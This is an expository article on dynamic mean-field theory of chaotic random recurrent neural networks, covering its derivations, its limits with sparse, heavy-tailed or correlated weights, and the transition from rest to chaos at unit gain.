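# Dynamic mean-field theory of chaotic random recurrent networks, and whether it explains any single network

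## Random recurrent networks and the questions asked about them

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units whose connections form loops, so a unit's output can pass through other units and return as part of its own input. In a random recurrent network, the strength of every connection is random. Researchers have studied such networks since around 1970, partly as simplified models of brain tissue and partly as large systems wired without a plan. The best-known result comes from *Chaos in random neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, 1988), which showed that a very large random network passes from rest to chaos once its connections are strong enough. Its method, dynamic mean-field theory, replaces the many coupled units with a single unit driven by random input. The method uses the probability distribution of the connection strengths and doesn't require knowing the strengths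 in any one network.

### The model

The network has N units. A single number, x_i(t), describes unit i at time t, and one can think of it as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The unit's output is tanh(x_i), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and stands in for the neuron's firing rate (since rates cannot be negative, it is best read as a deviation from some baseline). The units obey

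$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\tanh(x_j), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The term −x_i is a leak. With no input, x_i would shrink toward zero by a factor of e per unit of time. The sum is the input from the rest of the network. The weight J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits it. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, read the equation as Kirchhoff's current law for a cell, in which the current charging the membrane equals the current through the membrane's resistance plus the current due to other cells.

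The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g is the gain. A computer draws them once and they stay fixed, which physicists call frozen, or quenched, disorder. The network has no outside input and no noise, so after the draw it is deterministic, and the same starting state always leads to the same activity. The ensemble is the set of all networks one could draw in this way, together with the probability distribution. A single network with its weights fixed is a realization, or a draw.

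Dividing the variance of the weights by N keeps the total input to each unit about the same size as the network grows. Each unit receives about N contributions of random sign, and the variances of independent contributions add, so the total has a variance of roughly g² times the mean squared output. If the weights had a fixed size, the input would grow like the square root of N, and nearly every unit in a large network would be stuck near −1 or 1. For N = 1000 and g = 2, the network has a million weights with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Few of them have much effect alone, but together they produce an input of order one. The weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution for convenience. Crisanti and Sompolinsky note that in the limit of large N only the mean and variance of the weights matter, provided the higher moments do not grow too fast.

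Independence also means that J_ij is unrelated to J_ji. If the two were always equal, there would be an energy that the dynamics could only lower, and the network would eventually stop changing. No such energy exists for asymmetric weights, so activity can continue forever.

(Some papers put g elsewhere. Crisanti and Sompolinsky write the output as tanh(g h_i) and give the weights variance 1/N. Setting x_i = g h_i turns their equation into the one above.)

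### Rest, cycles and chaos

The state of the network at any moment is a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space, and this point traces out a trajectory over time. Trajectories in this model can show several kinds of long-term behavior.

A fixed point is a state in which every dx_i/dt is zero, so a network placed there stays there. The state with all x_i equal to zero is always a fixed point because tanh(0) = 0. Whether the network returns to it after a small push depends on g. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the network repeats with a fixed period. In chaos, the activity stays bounded but neither settles nor repeats, and two nearly identical states drift apart exponentially fast. Activity in this model is always bounded because tanh never exceeds 1 in size and the leak pulls large values of x_i back toward zero.

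The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, puts a number on the drifting apart. Take two copies of one network, with exactly the same weights, and start them in states a tiny distance d(0) from each other. While the distance remains small, it grows or shrinks on average as

$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The exact definition of the largest Lyapunov exponent λ takes the initial distance d(0) between two copies of the network to zero, and then takes the long-time limit of ln[d(t)/d(0)]/t. λ is negative at a stable fixed point and zero on a stable limit cycle, because a shift along the loop neither grows nor shrinks. If activity is bounded, a positive λ indicates chaos. With λ = 0.1, a difference of one part in a million grows to order one after about 140 units of time, and from then on the state of one copy is little help in predicting the state of the other.

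A network of N units has N Lyapunov exponents, since the rate of separation depends on the direction of the initial displacement. A generic displacement has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates (Clark, 2026), so the largest exponent alone determines whether there is chaos. The 1988 letter calculated only the largest exponent and named the distribution of all N as an open problem. Clark's *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* gives a solution for large N.

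The autocorrelation of a unit's activity is the average of x_i(t) x_i(t+τ) as a function of the delay τ. At τ = 0 it is the mean square of the activity, which measures how strongly the unit fluctuates. At a fixed point it is constant in τ, and on a limit cycle it oscillates with the cycle's period. In the chaotic state of this model it decays to zero, so a unit's value now is uncorrelated with its value much later. A decaying autocorrelation does not by itself prove chaos, because a stable unit driven by outside noise has one too. Telling the two cases apart requires the Lyapunov exponent.

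### Averages over time, units and draws

The word "average" in the last paragraph hides a choice. One can fix a network and a unit and average over time:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T x_i(t)\,x_i(t+\tau)\,dt \quad \text{for large } T.$$

One can fix a network and a moment t and average over its units:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i(t)\,x_i(t+\tau).$$

One can also redraw the weights many times and average over the draws. This disorder average differs in kind from an average over time or over units because it involves other networks. Someone with a single network can measure the time and unit averages, but would have to build more networks to measure the disorder average.

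Crisanti and Sompolinsky observe that, for fixed weights, the correlation functions are "random quantities" that depend on the weight matrix. No one can write them down in closed form for a million arbitrary weights, but one can calculate their average over all possible weights, which is why the theory needs this disorder average.

A disorder average need not describe any actual network. Every weight averages to zero over the disorder, so the average weight matrix is all zeros. A network with that matrix has no connections, and its activity decays to rest for any g. The autocorrelation averaged over units, however, is self-averaging, meaning that its variation from draw to draw vanishes as N grows. Its value in one large network is therefore close to the ensemble average.

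### Where the model came from

Crisanti and Sompolinsky trace this class of models to Shun-ichi Amari. In *Characteristics of Random Nets of Analog Neuron-Like Elements*, Amari (1972) studied the behavior of a randomly connected net as a whole rather than the behavior of its single elements. He summarized the net's state with two statistical parameters and, under some assumptions about the randomness, derived equations for those parameters alone. He found that a net of statistically symmetric structure has either one or two stable states. The paper contains the idea of a theory of the whole ensemble sixteen years before the letter, but it does not describe chaos.

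The mathematics came from the study of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which some pairs of atoms favor pointing the same way and others favor pointing opposite ways, in no regular pattern. No arrangement satisfies all the pairs, and the material gets stuck in one of an enormous number of arrangements that satisfy only some of them. Sompolinsky (1988) compared spin glasses with nerve tissue in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, an article in *Physics Today*. Both have positive and negative connections, and in both each element has a great many partners (about ten thousand for a typical cortical neuron). But he noted that heredity and learning shape the connections between neurons, so they are not simply random. They are also seldom symmetric, while the forces between spins always are.

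Physicists had by then begun to study theoretical models of magnets with asymmetric bonds between spins. *Dynamics of spin systems with randomly asymmetric bonds* reports a calculation in which random asymmetry of any strength destroys the frozen spin-glass state. The spins keep fluctuating because the system generates its own noise in addition to thermal noise. Sompolinsky's article reports something similar for large networks of two-state neurons. With random asymmetry, their trajectories are always chaotic, even at zero temperature, where there is no external noise. A finite network of this kind may still have stable states, but the time it takes to find one grows exponentially with the network's size.

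The 1988 letter extended this to units that vary smoothly and have no temperature. It was four pages long in *Physical Review Letters*, and the full calculation was not published until 2018, when Crisanti and Sompolinsky expanded a manuscript they had left unpublished since 1988. Kadmon (2024), in *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks*, considers it one of the letter's greatest technical contributions to have linked the theory of chaos with dynamic mean-field theory, which already existed for disordered magnets. Until then, physicists had seen transitions from order to chaos only in systems with a few variables.

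Random recurrent networks also interested neuroscientists, who wanted to explain why neurons in the brain fire irregularly. Kadmon notes that a neuron taken out of the brain and given a constant current responds in an orderly way that simple models predict well. Inside a large network, the same neuron fires irregularly, and its response to a stimulus differs from one presentation to the next. The irregularity therefore seems to arise from the connections. Sompolinsky (2024) recalls in *Deciphering the mysteries of the neural code* that the circuit models of the time behaved regularly, and theorists had to add noise to them ad hoc. A network that produces irregular activity from fixed, disordered wiring alone doesn't need added noise.

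Kadmon and Sompolinsky differ a little on how much of the puzzle the letter solved. Kadmon calls it the first mathematical explanation of how reliable parts can make an erratic whole. In his 2024 essay, Sompolinsky credits the solution to his later work with Carl van Vreeswijk on circuits in which strong excitation and strong inhibition balance each other. That mechanism is more realistic, because in the 1988 model a single unit excites some of its partners and inhibits others, which cortical neurons generally do not do. Even so, Clark notes that the older model's chaotic phase has long served as a model of spontaneous activity in the cortex.

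### Three questions about one chaotic network

Suppose that someone draws a network with N = 1000 and g = 2, runs it, measures a positive Lyapunov exponent, and plots the activity of unit 17, which happens to be climbing steeply. They might ask for an explanation of any of the following:

- Why are networks drawn in this way chaotic?
- Why is this particular network chaotic?
- Why does this unit of this network move as it does now?

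Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers built their theory to answer the question about networks drawn in this way. They used the variance of the weights and the shape of tanh to derive a critical gain, equal to 1 in this model, above which almost every sufficiently large network is chaotic. Kadmon points out that ordinary dynamical systems theory describes well how a network passes from a fixed point to a periodic orbit, whereas this transition to chaos has only a statistical description, in the limit of very many units.

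People disagree about whether the same theory also explains why the particular network is chaotic. One could argue that it does, because the network's gain is 2 and nearly all large networks with that gain are chaotic. Others could object that the distribution leaves a tiny but positive probability of drawing a network in which all million weights are close to zero. That network would go to rest, although its weights come from the same distribution with the same g. On this view, the explanation has to cite a difference between the two networks, and a property of the distribution cannot be one because both networks share it.

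The steep climb of unit 17 depends on the weights it receives and on what the other 999 units are doing at that moment. Mean-field theory replaces both with random input that has the right statistics. *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon, 2026) argues that the theory can still be used to predict a single unit exactly in some networks, and contrasts this with the usual understanding that it gives only the odds of such a climb. If one replaces tanh with the error function, which has almost the same shape, then in the limit of large N the exact past of a single unit determines its entire future, even though the network is chaotic. The prediction requires the autocorrelation from the theory and a perfect record of that unit's past, but no knowledge of the weights or the other units. With tanh, some of the unit's future remains uncertain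 however well one knows its past. Even where the prediction works, it doesn't identify which connections drove the unit upward.

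## How the theory replaces many coupled units with one

Dynamic mean-field theory replaces the rest of the network with a random input to a single unit, and the statistics of that input must match those of the unit's own output. Physicists derive the theory either from a short argument about sums of random numbers, which assumes independence, or from a longer path-integral calculation that does not need this assumption.

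### The input as a sum of many small terms

The rest of the network acts on unit i only through the total input

$$\eta_i(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}J_{ij}\tanh(x_j(t)).$$

Imagine for a moment that someone chose the activities x_j(t) in advance, with no regard to the weights. Only the weights are then random, and η_i(t) is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian with mean zero. Its covariance between two times, averaged over draws of the weights, is

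$$\langle \eta_i(t)\,\eta_i(t')\rangle_J=\sum_{j,k}\langle J_{ij}J_{ik}\rangle\tanh(x_j(t))\tanh(x_k(t'))=g^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\tanh(x_j(t))\tanh(x_j(t')).$$

The terms with j ≠ k average to zero because the weights are independent, and each of the N terms with j = k has a factor of g²/N. Two different units share no incoming weights, so their inputs are independent. Samuelides and Cessac, in *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics*, build a rigorous version of the theory on this observation.

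In a real network, the activities depend on the weights, including the weights that multiply them in the sum. The intuitive derivation assumes that in a large network this dependence becomes negligible and the units are also nearly independent of one another. Amari called this assumption "local chaos", where "chaos" means statistical independence, as in Boltzmann's theory of gases, rather than sensitivity to initial conditions. Samuelides and Cessac note that in this model the assumption gives exactly the same results as more elaborate methods, though they admit that it "may look entirely wrong at first glance".

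A rough estimate shows why this replacement works. Unit i affects its own input through the other units. Its output reaches unit j through J_ji, changes that unit's activity, and returns through J_ij. The total feedback is a sum of N products J_ij J_ji, each multiplied by a response factor of order one. The products have random signs and a typical size of g²/N, so their sum is about g²/√N in size, which vanishes as N grows. For N = 1000 and g = 2, the feedback is roughly 0.13, compared with a total input of about 1.4.

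### The closed equation

With the feedback gone, every unit obeys the same equation and differs from the others only in its sample of the random input. One can therefore drop the index i and write

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+\eta(t),\qquad \langle\eta(t)\,\eta(t+\tau)\rangle=g^2C(\tau),\qquad C(\tau)=\langle\tanh(x(t))\tanh(x(t+\tau))\rangle.$$

The angle brackets now denote an average over samples of the zero-mean Gaussian signal η, and C(τ) is the autocorrelation of the unit's output. C determines the covariance of the input, and the input determines the output, so a solution must be self-consistent, meaning that the output's autocorrelation must equal the C used to generate the input. One could look for a solution by guessing C, generating many samples of η with covariance g²C, running the unit on each, measuring C from the results, and repeating with the measured C until it stops changing.

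Samuelides and Cessac show that this isn't circular when time runs in discrete steps from a given starting distribution. The input at each step depends only on outputs at earlier steps, so each round of the procedure determines one more step, and T rounds determine T steps uniquely. A steady-state theory has no starting distribution, and its equations can have several solutions.

For the steady state one can go further and turn the three relations into a single equation for Δ(τ), the autocorrelation of x. Write the unit's equation at times t and s, multiply the two, and average:

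$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\Big)\Delta(t-s)=g^2C(t-s).$$

Because Δ depends only on the difference τ = t − s, the two first derivatives cancel and the mixed derivative becomes −Δ″. This leaves

$$\Delta(\tau)-\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2}=g^2C(\tau).$$

The last step is to express C through Δ. The unit's equation is linear in x once η is given, so x(t) is a weighted sum of past values of η, and a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian. The pair x(t), x(t+τ) is then a pair of Gaussian numbers, each with variance Δ(0), whose covariance is Δ(τ). One can build such a pair from a shared part z and two private parts. Averaging over the private parts first gives, for Δ(τ) ≥ 0,

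$$C(\tau)=\int Dz\left[\int Dy\,\tanh\!\Big(\sqrt{\Delta(0)-\Delta(\tau)}\;y+\sqrt{\Delta(\tau)}\;z\Big)\right]^2,$$

where Dz and Dy each stand for an average over a standard Gaussian variable. (For negative Δ(τ), use its absolute value and reverse the sign of C.) Substituting this into the equation for Δ closes the theory. A system of a thousand coupled equations with a million weights has become one ordinary differential equation for one function, with g as its only parameter. The unusual feature is that the unknown starting value Δ(0) also appears inside the equation.

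Schücker, Goedeke and colleagues (2016), in *Functional methods for disordered neural networks*, solved this equation for g = 2 and checked the solution against a simulated network of 5,000 units. The variance of x, Δ(0), is about 1.92. This is slightly less than the variance of the input, g²C(0), which is about 2.05, because the leak smooths the input's fastest fluctuations.

The network has no noise. The signal η stands for the activity of the other units, which is deterministic but looks random to anyone who knows only the distribution of the weights. Many physicists use "mean-field" in a different sense. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, distinguish this theory from the classic theory of magnets, which replaces the neighbors of each spin with their average and neglects fluctuations. That approach would fail here because the average input to a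 unit is zero. The version with a fluctuating field comes from work on spin glasses, where Sompolinsky and Zippelius had already reduced the dynamics to a single spin in a random field with self-consistent statistics.

### The path-integral derivation

Helias and Dahmen note that many later papers started from the single-unit equation in the 1988 letter. The full calculation by Crisanti and Sompolinsky derives the single-unit equation from the complete equations of the network, without assuming that the input is Gaussian.

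The first step is to write the dynamics as an integral over all conceivable histories of the network, including those that violate its equations. A delta function, which is zero wherever its argument is not zero, removes every history except the one the network actually follows. Expressing the delta function as a Fourier integral introduces an auxiliary variable x̂_i(t) for each unit, and the result is the generating functional

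$$Z_J[b]=\int \mathcal{D}x\,\mathcal{D}\hat x\,\exp\!\left[-i\sum_i\int \hat x_i\Big(\frac{dx_i}{dt}+x_i-\sum_j J_{ij}\tanh x_j\Big)dt+\sum_i\int b_i\,x_i\,dt\right].$$

The functions b_i(t) are sources used to compute correlations. Differentiating Z_J with respect to b_i(t) and b_i(t′) and setting the sources to zero gives x_i(t) x_i(t′), and other correlations follow in the same way. Correlations between x and x̂ give the network's response to a small perturbation. The integral is no easier to solve than the original equations, but the weights appear only linearly in the exponent, so they are easy to average over.

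With the sources at zero, Z_J equals one for every choice of weights, because exactly one history satisfies the network's equations and it counts once. We can therefore average Z_J directly. In the equilibrium theory of spin glasses, the corresponding quantity is the partition function, which differs from sample to sample and is the denominator of every average. Physicists then have to average its logarithm, usually with the replica trick, as Zou and Huang (2023) explain in *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks*. Here the denominator is always one, so differentiating the averaged Z_J gives the averaged correlations.

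Each weight J_ij multiplies a single number, A_ij = ∫ x̂_i(t) tanh(x_j(t)) dt. Since the weights are independent, one can average over each separately:

$$\big\langle e^{\,iJ_{ij}A_{ij}}\big\rangle_J=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{g^2}{2N}A_{ij}^2\Big).$$

Multiplying these factors for all pairs of units adds to the exponent the term

$$-\frac{g^2}{2}\iint\Big(\sum_i\hat x_i(t)\,\hat x_i(t')\Big)\,C(t,t')\,dt\,dt',\qquad C(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_j\tanh(x_j(t))\tanh(x_j(t')).$$

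The individual weights have disappeared. The units still interact, but only through C, the autocorrelation of the output averaged over the population. One now treats C as a variable in its own right and uses a second auxiliary variable Ĉ to enforce its definition. For any given C the exponent splits into N separate pieces, one per unit, and the averaged functional takes the form

$$\overline{Z}=\int \mathcal{D}C\,\mathcal{D}\hat C\;e^{-N\mathcal{L}[C,\hat C]}.$$

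So far the calculation has not relied on the network being large, except to drop a self-connection term that Schücker and colleagues neglect because it is smaller by a factor of N. Because N multiplies ℒ, the integral concentrates around the saddle point, where ℒ is stationary, as N grows. At this point Ĉ is zero, and C(t,t′) equals the average of tanh(x(t)) tanh(x(t′)) for a single unit. The remaining terms in that unit's exponent are those of a Gaussian input with covariance g²C. This gives the same single-unit equation, but the Gaussian input is now derived instead of assumed.

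Crisanti and Sompolinsky use the variable h = x/g, whose autocorrelation is Δ_h = Δ/g². In this variable, the closed equation is Δ_h − Δ_h″ = C. Multiplying by g² gives the equation above, with the same function C because tanh(gh) = tanh(x).

With the longer route, one can also expand ℒ to second order around the saddle point to find the size of the fluctuations of C, which is of order 1/√N. Higher-order terms would give systematic corrections for networks of finite size. Crisanti and Sompolinsky present such corrections as an advantage of the method, though their paper concentrates on the limit of large N.

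The expansion is also used to determine which solutions of the closed equation are stable. Averaging over the weights can hide an instability, because a push to one unit may raise another unit's activity in one draw of the weights and lower it in the next. The average response can therefore stay small even when the response in every single network is growing. The squared response cannot cancel in this way, and the theory calculates its average by considering two copies of the network with identical weights and averaging over the weights once for both. A solution in which all activity is constant in time appears stable at every gain g when calculated with one copy, but the two-copy calculation shows that it is unstable for g > 1.

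An intuitive argument can sometimes work too. Crisanti and Sompolinsky calculate the Lyapunov exponent heuristically by assuming that a certain cross term vanishes, and they get the correct answer. But they object that nobody can tell in advance when such an assumption is safe.

### What goes in and what drops out

Both derivations require the weights to be independent, so that one can average over each separately. They also require N to be large and the variance of the weights to shrink like 1/N. The mean weight can be zero or a constant divided by N. A nonzero mean favors excitation or inhibition throughout the network and adds an average input to the single-unit equation.

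The closed equation depends on the network only through g and the function tanh, so it leaves out the wiring, such as whether unit 402 excites unit 17. Renumbering the units leaves C unchanged, as does drawing a new set of weights, up to fluctuations that vanish as N grows. One cannot recover any weight from η. If the units of a particular network had different roles, the theory would still describe them all in the same way.

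The closed equation also doesn't depend on the shape of the weight distribution beyond its variance. If the weights are not Gaussian, averaging exp(iJ_ij A_ij) in the path integral also produces terms with A³, A⁴ and so on. Their coefficients are the higher cumulants of the weights, which measure departures from a Gaussian shape. Suppose that each weight is drawn from a fixed distribution and then divided by √N. Its variance is then of order 1/N, its third cumulant of order N^(−3/2) and its fourth of order 1/N². Summed over N² pairs, these contribute terms of order N, √N and 1 respectively. Only the variance term grows as fast as the factor N in the exponent, so the others become negligible in large networks. A network whose weights are +g/√N or −g/√N, with random signs, therefore has the same closed equation as a Gaussian network.

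Samuelides and Cessac give a precise condition under which their rigorous results hold for weights that are not Gaussian. Besides the right mean and variance, there must be positive constants a and D, the same for all N, such that

$$\big\langle \exp(aN J_{ij}^2)\big\rangle\le D.$$

This limits how often a weight can be much larger than 1/√N. The network of random signs passes, since NJ² is always g².

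Replacing the network with one effective unit can fail when connections are sparse. Suppose each unit receives on average K connections of strength ±g/√K, and all other weights are zero. The variance of the weights is still g²/N, but the fourth moment is g⁴/(KN), so its total contribution is of order N/K. If K stays fixed, this grows as fast as the contribution from the variance. The input to a unit is then a sum of about K terms, and some units have more connections than others. *Classes of non-Gaussian random matrices* (2025) analyzes a system with non-Gaussian couplings and finds differences between units that survive in the limit of infinite N, so one effective unit can no longer represent them all. The theory has to include an additional random number, constant in time, that differs from unit to unit, and the fluctuating input is no longer Gaussian. The problem is small when K is large,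 as in cortex, where neurons receive thousands of inputs and N/K is a minor correction to N.

### Heavy-tailed weights

A more serious failure occurs when the weights have infinite variance. This is the case for Lévy alpha-stable distributions with α between 0 and 2, where the probability of a weight larger than u falls off only as u^(−α). The Cauchy distribution is the case α = 1, and the Gaussian is the limiting case α = 2. When α is below 2, the weights have to shrink like N^(−1/α) to keep the input finite, but the largest of a unit's N incoming weights remains of order one however large N is, so a few strong connections can dominate the input.

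Repeating the intuitive argument with such weights gives an input that is itself alpha-stable. If the input at times t_1, t_2, … is multiplied by arbitrary numbers k_1, k_2, …, its statistics follow from

$$\Big\langle \exp\Big(i\sum_a k_a\,\eta(t_a)\Big)\Big\rangle=\exp\Big(-g^\alpha\Big\langle\Big|\sum_a k_a\tanh(x(t_a))\Big|^\alpha\Big\rangle\Big),$$

where g now sets the typical size of the weights instead of their variance. For α = 2, expanding the square leaves only averages of products at two times, which is why C(τ) is enough in the Gaussian case. For smaller α there is no such expansion, and self-consistency involves the joint distribution of the output at all times. The activity x also has infinite variance, so the equation for Δ(τ) has no meaning. Some form of mean-field theory survives even so. Kuśmierz, Ogawa and Toyoizumi (2019), in *Edge of chaos and avalanches in neural networks*,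 studied heavy-tailed networks of two-state units and report that mean-field equations correctly predict the mean activity in the limit of large N.

The infinite-N limit can be misleading, however. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the theory for infinite N predicts an unstable resting state, and therefore chaos, at every gain. Finite networks instead show a sharp transition between rest and chaos. The self-consistency condition suggests why. When activity has a very small typical size s, the average of |tanh(x)|^α includes rare units with much larger activity. Each tenfold range of sizes from s up to 1 contributes about equally, so the average is roughly s^α times log(1/s). The logarithm grows without limit as s shrinks, so any gain above zero amplifies a sufficiently small disturbance. In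 a network of N units, no activity is much larger than N^(1/α) times s, so the logarithm stops growing and a low gain leaves the network at rest. By this estimate, the critical gain falls toward zero as N increases, but only as an inverse power of log N, so the infinite-N theory would give the wrong answer for weakly coupled networks of any realistic size.

Xie and colleagues calculated the transition point for finite networks. They also found that heavy-tailed networks stay close to the edge of chaos over a wider range of parameters than Gaussian networks do, but have activity that varies in fewer dimensions.

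### Correlated reciprocal weights

The assumption that J_ij and J_ji are independent also fails in the brain. Pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, and those connections tend to be stronger than one-way connections. Models usually account for this by keeping Gaussian weights of variance g²/N and giving each reciprocal pair a correlation ρ, so that ⟨J_ij J_ji⟩ = ρg²/N. The correlation ρ is 0 for independent weights and 1 for symmetric weights.

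The round trips in the intuitive argument no longer cancel, because each product J_ij J_ji now has an average of ρg²/N, and N of them add up to ρg², which does not shrink as the network grows. Zou and Huang's derivation explains that J_ij becomes correlated with the output of unit j through J_ji, so the central limit theorem no longer applies. In the path integral, averaging over a reciprocal pair produces a term in A_ij A_ji, which requires a second collective variable besides C. This variable measures how strongly a unit's output responds to an earlier push.

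One can obtain the corrected equation by adding a single unit to a large network and following its influence out and back, which Zou and Huang call the dynamical cavity method. The result is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x(t)+\eta(t)+\rho g^2\int_{-\infty}^{t}R(t-s)\,\tanh(x(s))\,ds.$$

Here η is Gaussian with covariance g²C as before, and R(t−s) is the average change in a unit's output at time t caused by a brief input at time s, divided by the size of that input. C and R must both be self-consistent. The new term feeds the unit's own past output back to it. Because this feedback passes through tanh, x is no longer Gaussian, and the formula for C in terms of Δ no longer holds. In general one has to solve the equations numerically.

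Near rest the echo is simple enough to calculate by hand. There tanh(x) is almost equal to x, and a constant input of size ε eventually raises x by R₀ε. The echo adds to the input, so R₀ = 1 + ρg²R₀². Slow fluctuations just sustain themselves when the variance they produce equals the variance they started with, which requires g²R₀² = 1. Substituting gives R₀ = 1 + ρ, and the critical gain is

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

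*Correlations between synapses in pairs of neurons slow down dynamics* (Martí, Brunel and Ostojic, 2017) derives the same threshold from the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. With ρ = 0.5, the resting state becomes unstable at a gain of about 0.67 instead of 1.

Martí and colleagues also found that the echo slows the network down. Below the threshold, where activity would otherwise die out, they added weak noise and derived an exact formula for the autocorrelation. It agreed with the numerical solution of the mean-field equations and with simulations of 10,000 units, except at long delays, where the network's finite size blurred the simulated curve. For weak correlation and a gain close to the threshold, the rate of decay is proportional to (1−ρ)/(1+ρ), provided one adjusts g to keep the distance from instability fixed. A correlation of 0.2 thus makes the autocorrelation last about 1.5 times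 as long. For the chaotic state they relied on simulations, which showed a much larger slowing.

Symmetry also changes how many fixed points a network has. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) calculates how quickly their number grows with N when the network becomes chaotic. Positive correlations suppress the growth and negative correlations accelerate it, even though positive correlations make the resting state unstable at a lower gain.

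All of this concerns a correlation that is the same for every pair of units. Learning can correlate weights in ways that depend on what the network has learned, and Samuelides and Cessac thought that no mean-field method they knew could handle that case.

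## The transition from rest to chaos

The autocorrelation Δ(τ) obeys a closed equation with the same form as Newton's law for a particle moving in a potential. Solving it shows why a very large network changes from rest to chaos at g = 1.

### The autocorrelation as a moving particle

Once Δ(0) has a value, the output autocorrelation C depends on the delay only through Δ(τ). The closed equation, rearranged as Δ″ = Δ − g²C, therefore sets an acceleration equal to a force that depends only on position. One can write that force as the slope of a potential V:

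$$\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2}=-\frac{\partial V}{\partial\Delta},\qquad V(\Delta)=-\frac{\Delta^2}{2}+g^2\int_0^{\Delta}C(D)\,dD.$$

Δ is the particle's position and the delay τ plays the role of time. The particle moves without friction, so the sum of its kinetic and potential energy, ½(dΔ/dτ)² + V(Δ), stays constant.

The particle starts at rest at Δ(0). An autocorrelation has the same value at τ and −τ, and without noise it is smooth at τ = 0, so its slope there must be zero. In a chaotic network Δ decays to zero, so the particle must come to rest at zero, because if it arrived with any speed left it would roll past.

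At both ends of this journey the kinetic energy is zero, so the potential energy must be the same at both ends too. V(0) is zero by definition, which gives the condition V(Δ(0)) = 0. This determines the unknown Δ(0), though not as simply as in mechanics, because Δ(0) also appears inside C and changing it reshapes the whole potential. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, rearranged the condition into a formula for the gain. For tanh it reads

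$$g^2=\frac{\Delta(0)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}[\ln\cosh x]},$$

where x is a Gaussian variable with variance Δ(0). One can pick a value of Δ(0) and calculate the gain it belongs to. A value of 1.92 gives g = 2, in agreement with the solution that Schücker and colleagues checked against a simulated network.

No steady activity is possible when g is 1 or less. An autocorrelation is largest at τ = 0, so its second derivative there is zero or negative, and the closed equation gives Δ(0) ≤ g²C(0). C(0) is the average of tanh²(x), which is smaller than Δ(0), the average of x², unless x is always zero. Any activity would therefore require Δ(0) < g²Δ(0), which cannot hold for g ≤ 1. The only solution is Δ(0) = 0, with every unit at rest.

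### Several solutions above the critical gain

For g > 1, the condition V(Δ(0)) = 0 has a solution with Δ(0) above zero. The potential then has a hill at Δ = 0 and a valley on each side. The particle starts on the far slope of one valley, at the same height as the hilltop. It rolls down through the valley and climbs toward the hilltop, slowing as it approaches and never reaching it. This trajectory is the decaying autocorrelation of a chaotic network.

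Other starting points also give solutions to the equation, as Crisanti and Sompolinsky show. A particle that starts lower than the hilltop rolls back and forth within one valley, so Δ is periodic and always positive. One that starts higher crosses the hill, enters the other valley and returns, so Δ is periodic and changes sign. Both solutions would describe a network on a limit cycle. A particle placed at the bottom of the valley stays there, so Δ is constant and describes a fixed point at which the units have different nonzero activities.

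All of these solutions are self-consistent, so self-consistency alone doesn't determine what a large network will do. Crisanti and Sompolinsky found that only the decaying solution is stable. Their argument uses the same equation that gives the Lyapunov exponent.

### How small differences grow

To calculate the largest Lyapunov exponent, write δx_i for the difference between two copies of one network. While it stays small, it obeys

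$$\frac{d\,\delta x_i}{dt}=-\delta x_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\,\varphi'(x_j)\,\delta x_j,$$

where φ′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x) is the slope of the output function. Because these differences can cancel in an average, one follows their average product at two times t and s, whose equation follows in the same way as the one for Δ. If the distance between the copies grows as e^{λt}, the product has the form e^{λ(t+s)}ψ(t−s), and substituting this leaves an equation for ψ alone:

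$$-\frac{d^2\psi}{d\tau^2}+W(\tau)\,\psi=E\,\psi,\qquad W(\tau)=1-g^2\langle\varphi'(x(t))\,\varphi'(x(t+\tau))\rangle,\qquad E=1-(1+\lambda)^2.$$

This is the Schrödinger equation for a quantum particle on a line, with W as its potential and E as its energy. Nothing in the network is quantum mechanical, but a century of results about this equation can be reused. The lowest energy level E₀ gives the largest Lyapunov exponent,

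$$\lambda=-1+\sqrt{1-E_0},$$

so the network is chaotic exactly when E₀ is negative.

For a network at rest, φ′ is 1 everywhere and W is constant at 1 − g². The lowest level is then also 1 − g², which gives λ = g − 1. A small disturbance therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.2 when g = 0.8 and grows at a rate of 0.2 when g = 1.2. The eigenvalues of the weight matrix give the same critical gain, g = 1, because in a large network they fill a disk of radius g, and rest becomes unstable when the disk extends past 1.

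One can show without solving for E₀ that the decaying solution is chaotic. Differentiating the particle's equation of motion with respect to τ shows that its velocity, dΔ/dτ, satisfies the Schrödinger equation with E = 0. The velocity crosses zero only once, at τ = 0. By a standard result for this equation, the solution at the lowest level never crosses zero and the solution at the next level crosses it once. Exactly one level therefore lies below E = 0, so E₀ is negative and λ is positive for every g above 1.

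The periodic solutions fail for a related reason. A periodic Δ makes W periodic too, and the energy levels of a periodic potential merge into continuous bands, as they do for electrons in a crystal. Crisanti and Sompolinsky consider fluctuations in the correlation between two copies and require that none of them has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Causality adds a tiny positive shift to every eigenvalue. For the decaying solution, the levels near zero are isolated, so the shift moves the level at E = 0 slightly above zero and no other level takes its place. For a periodic solution, the shift moves a whole band, and some level in the band is still at zero.

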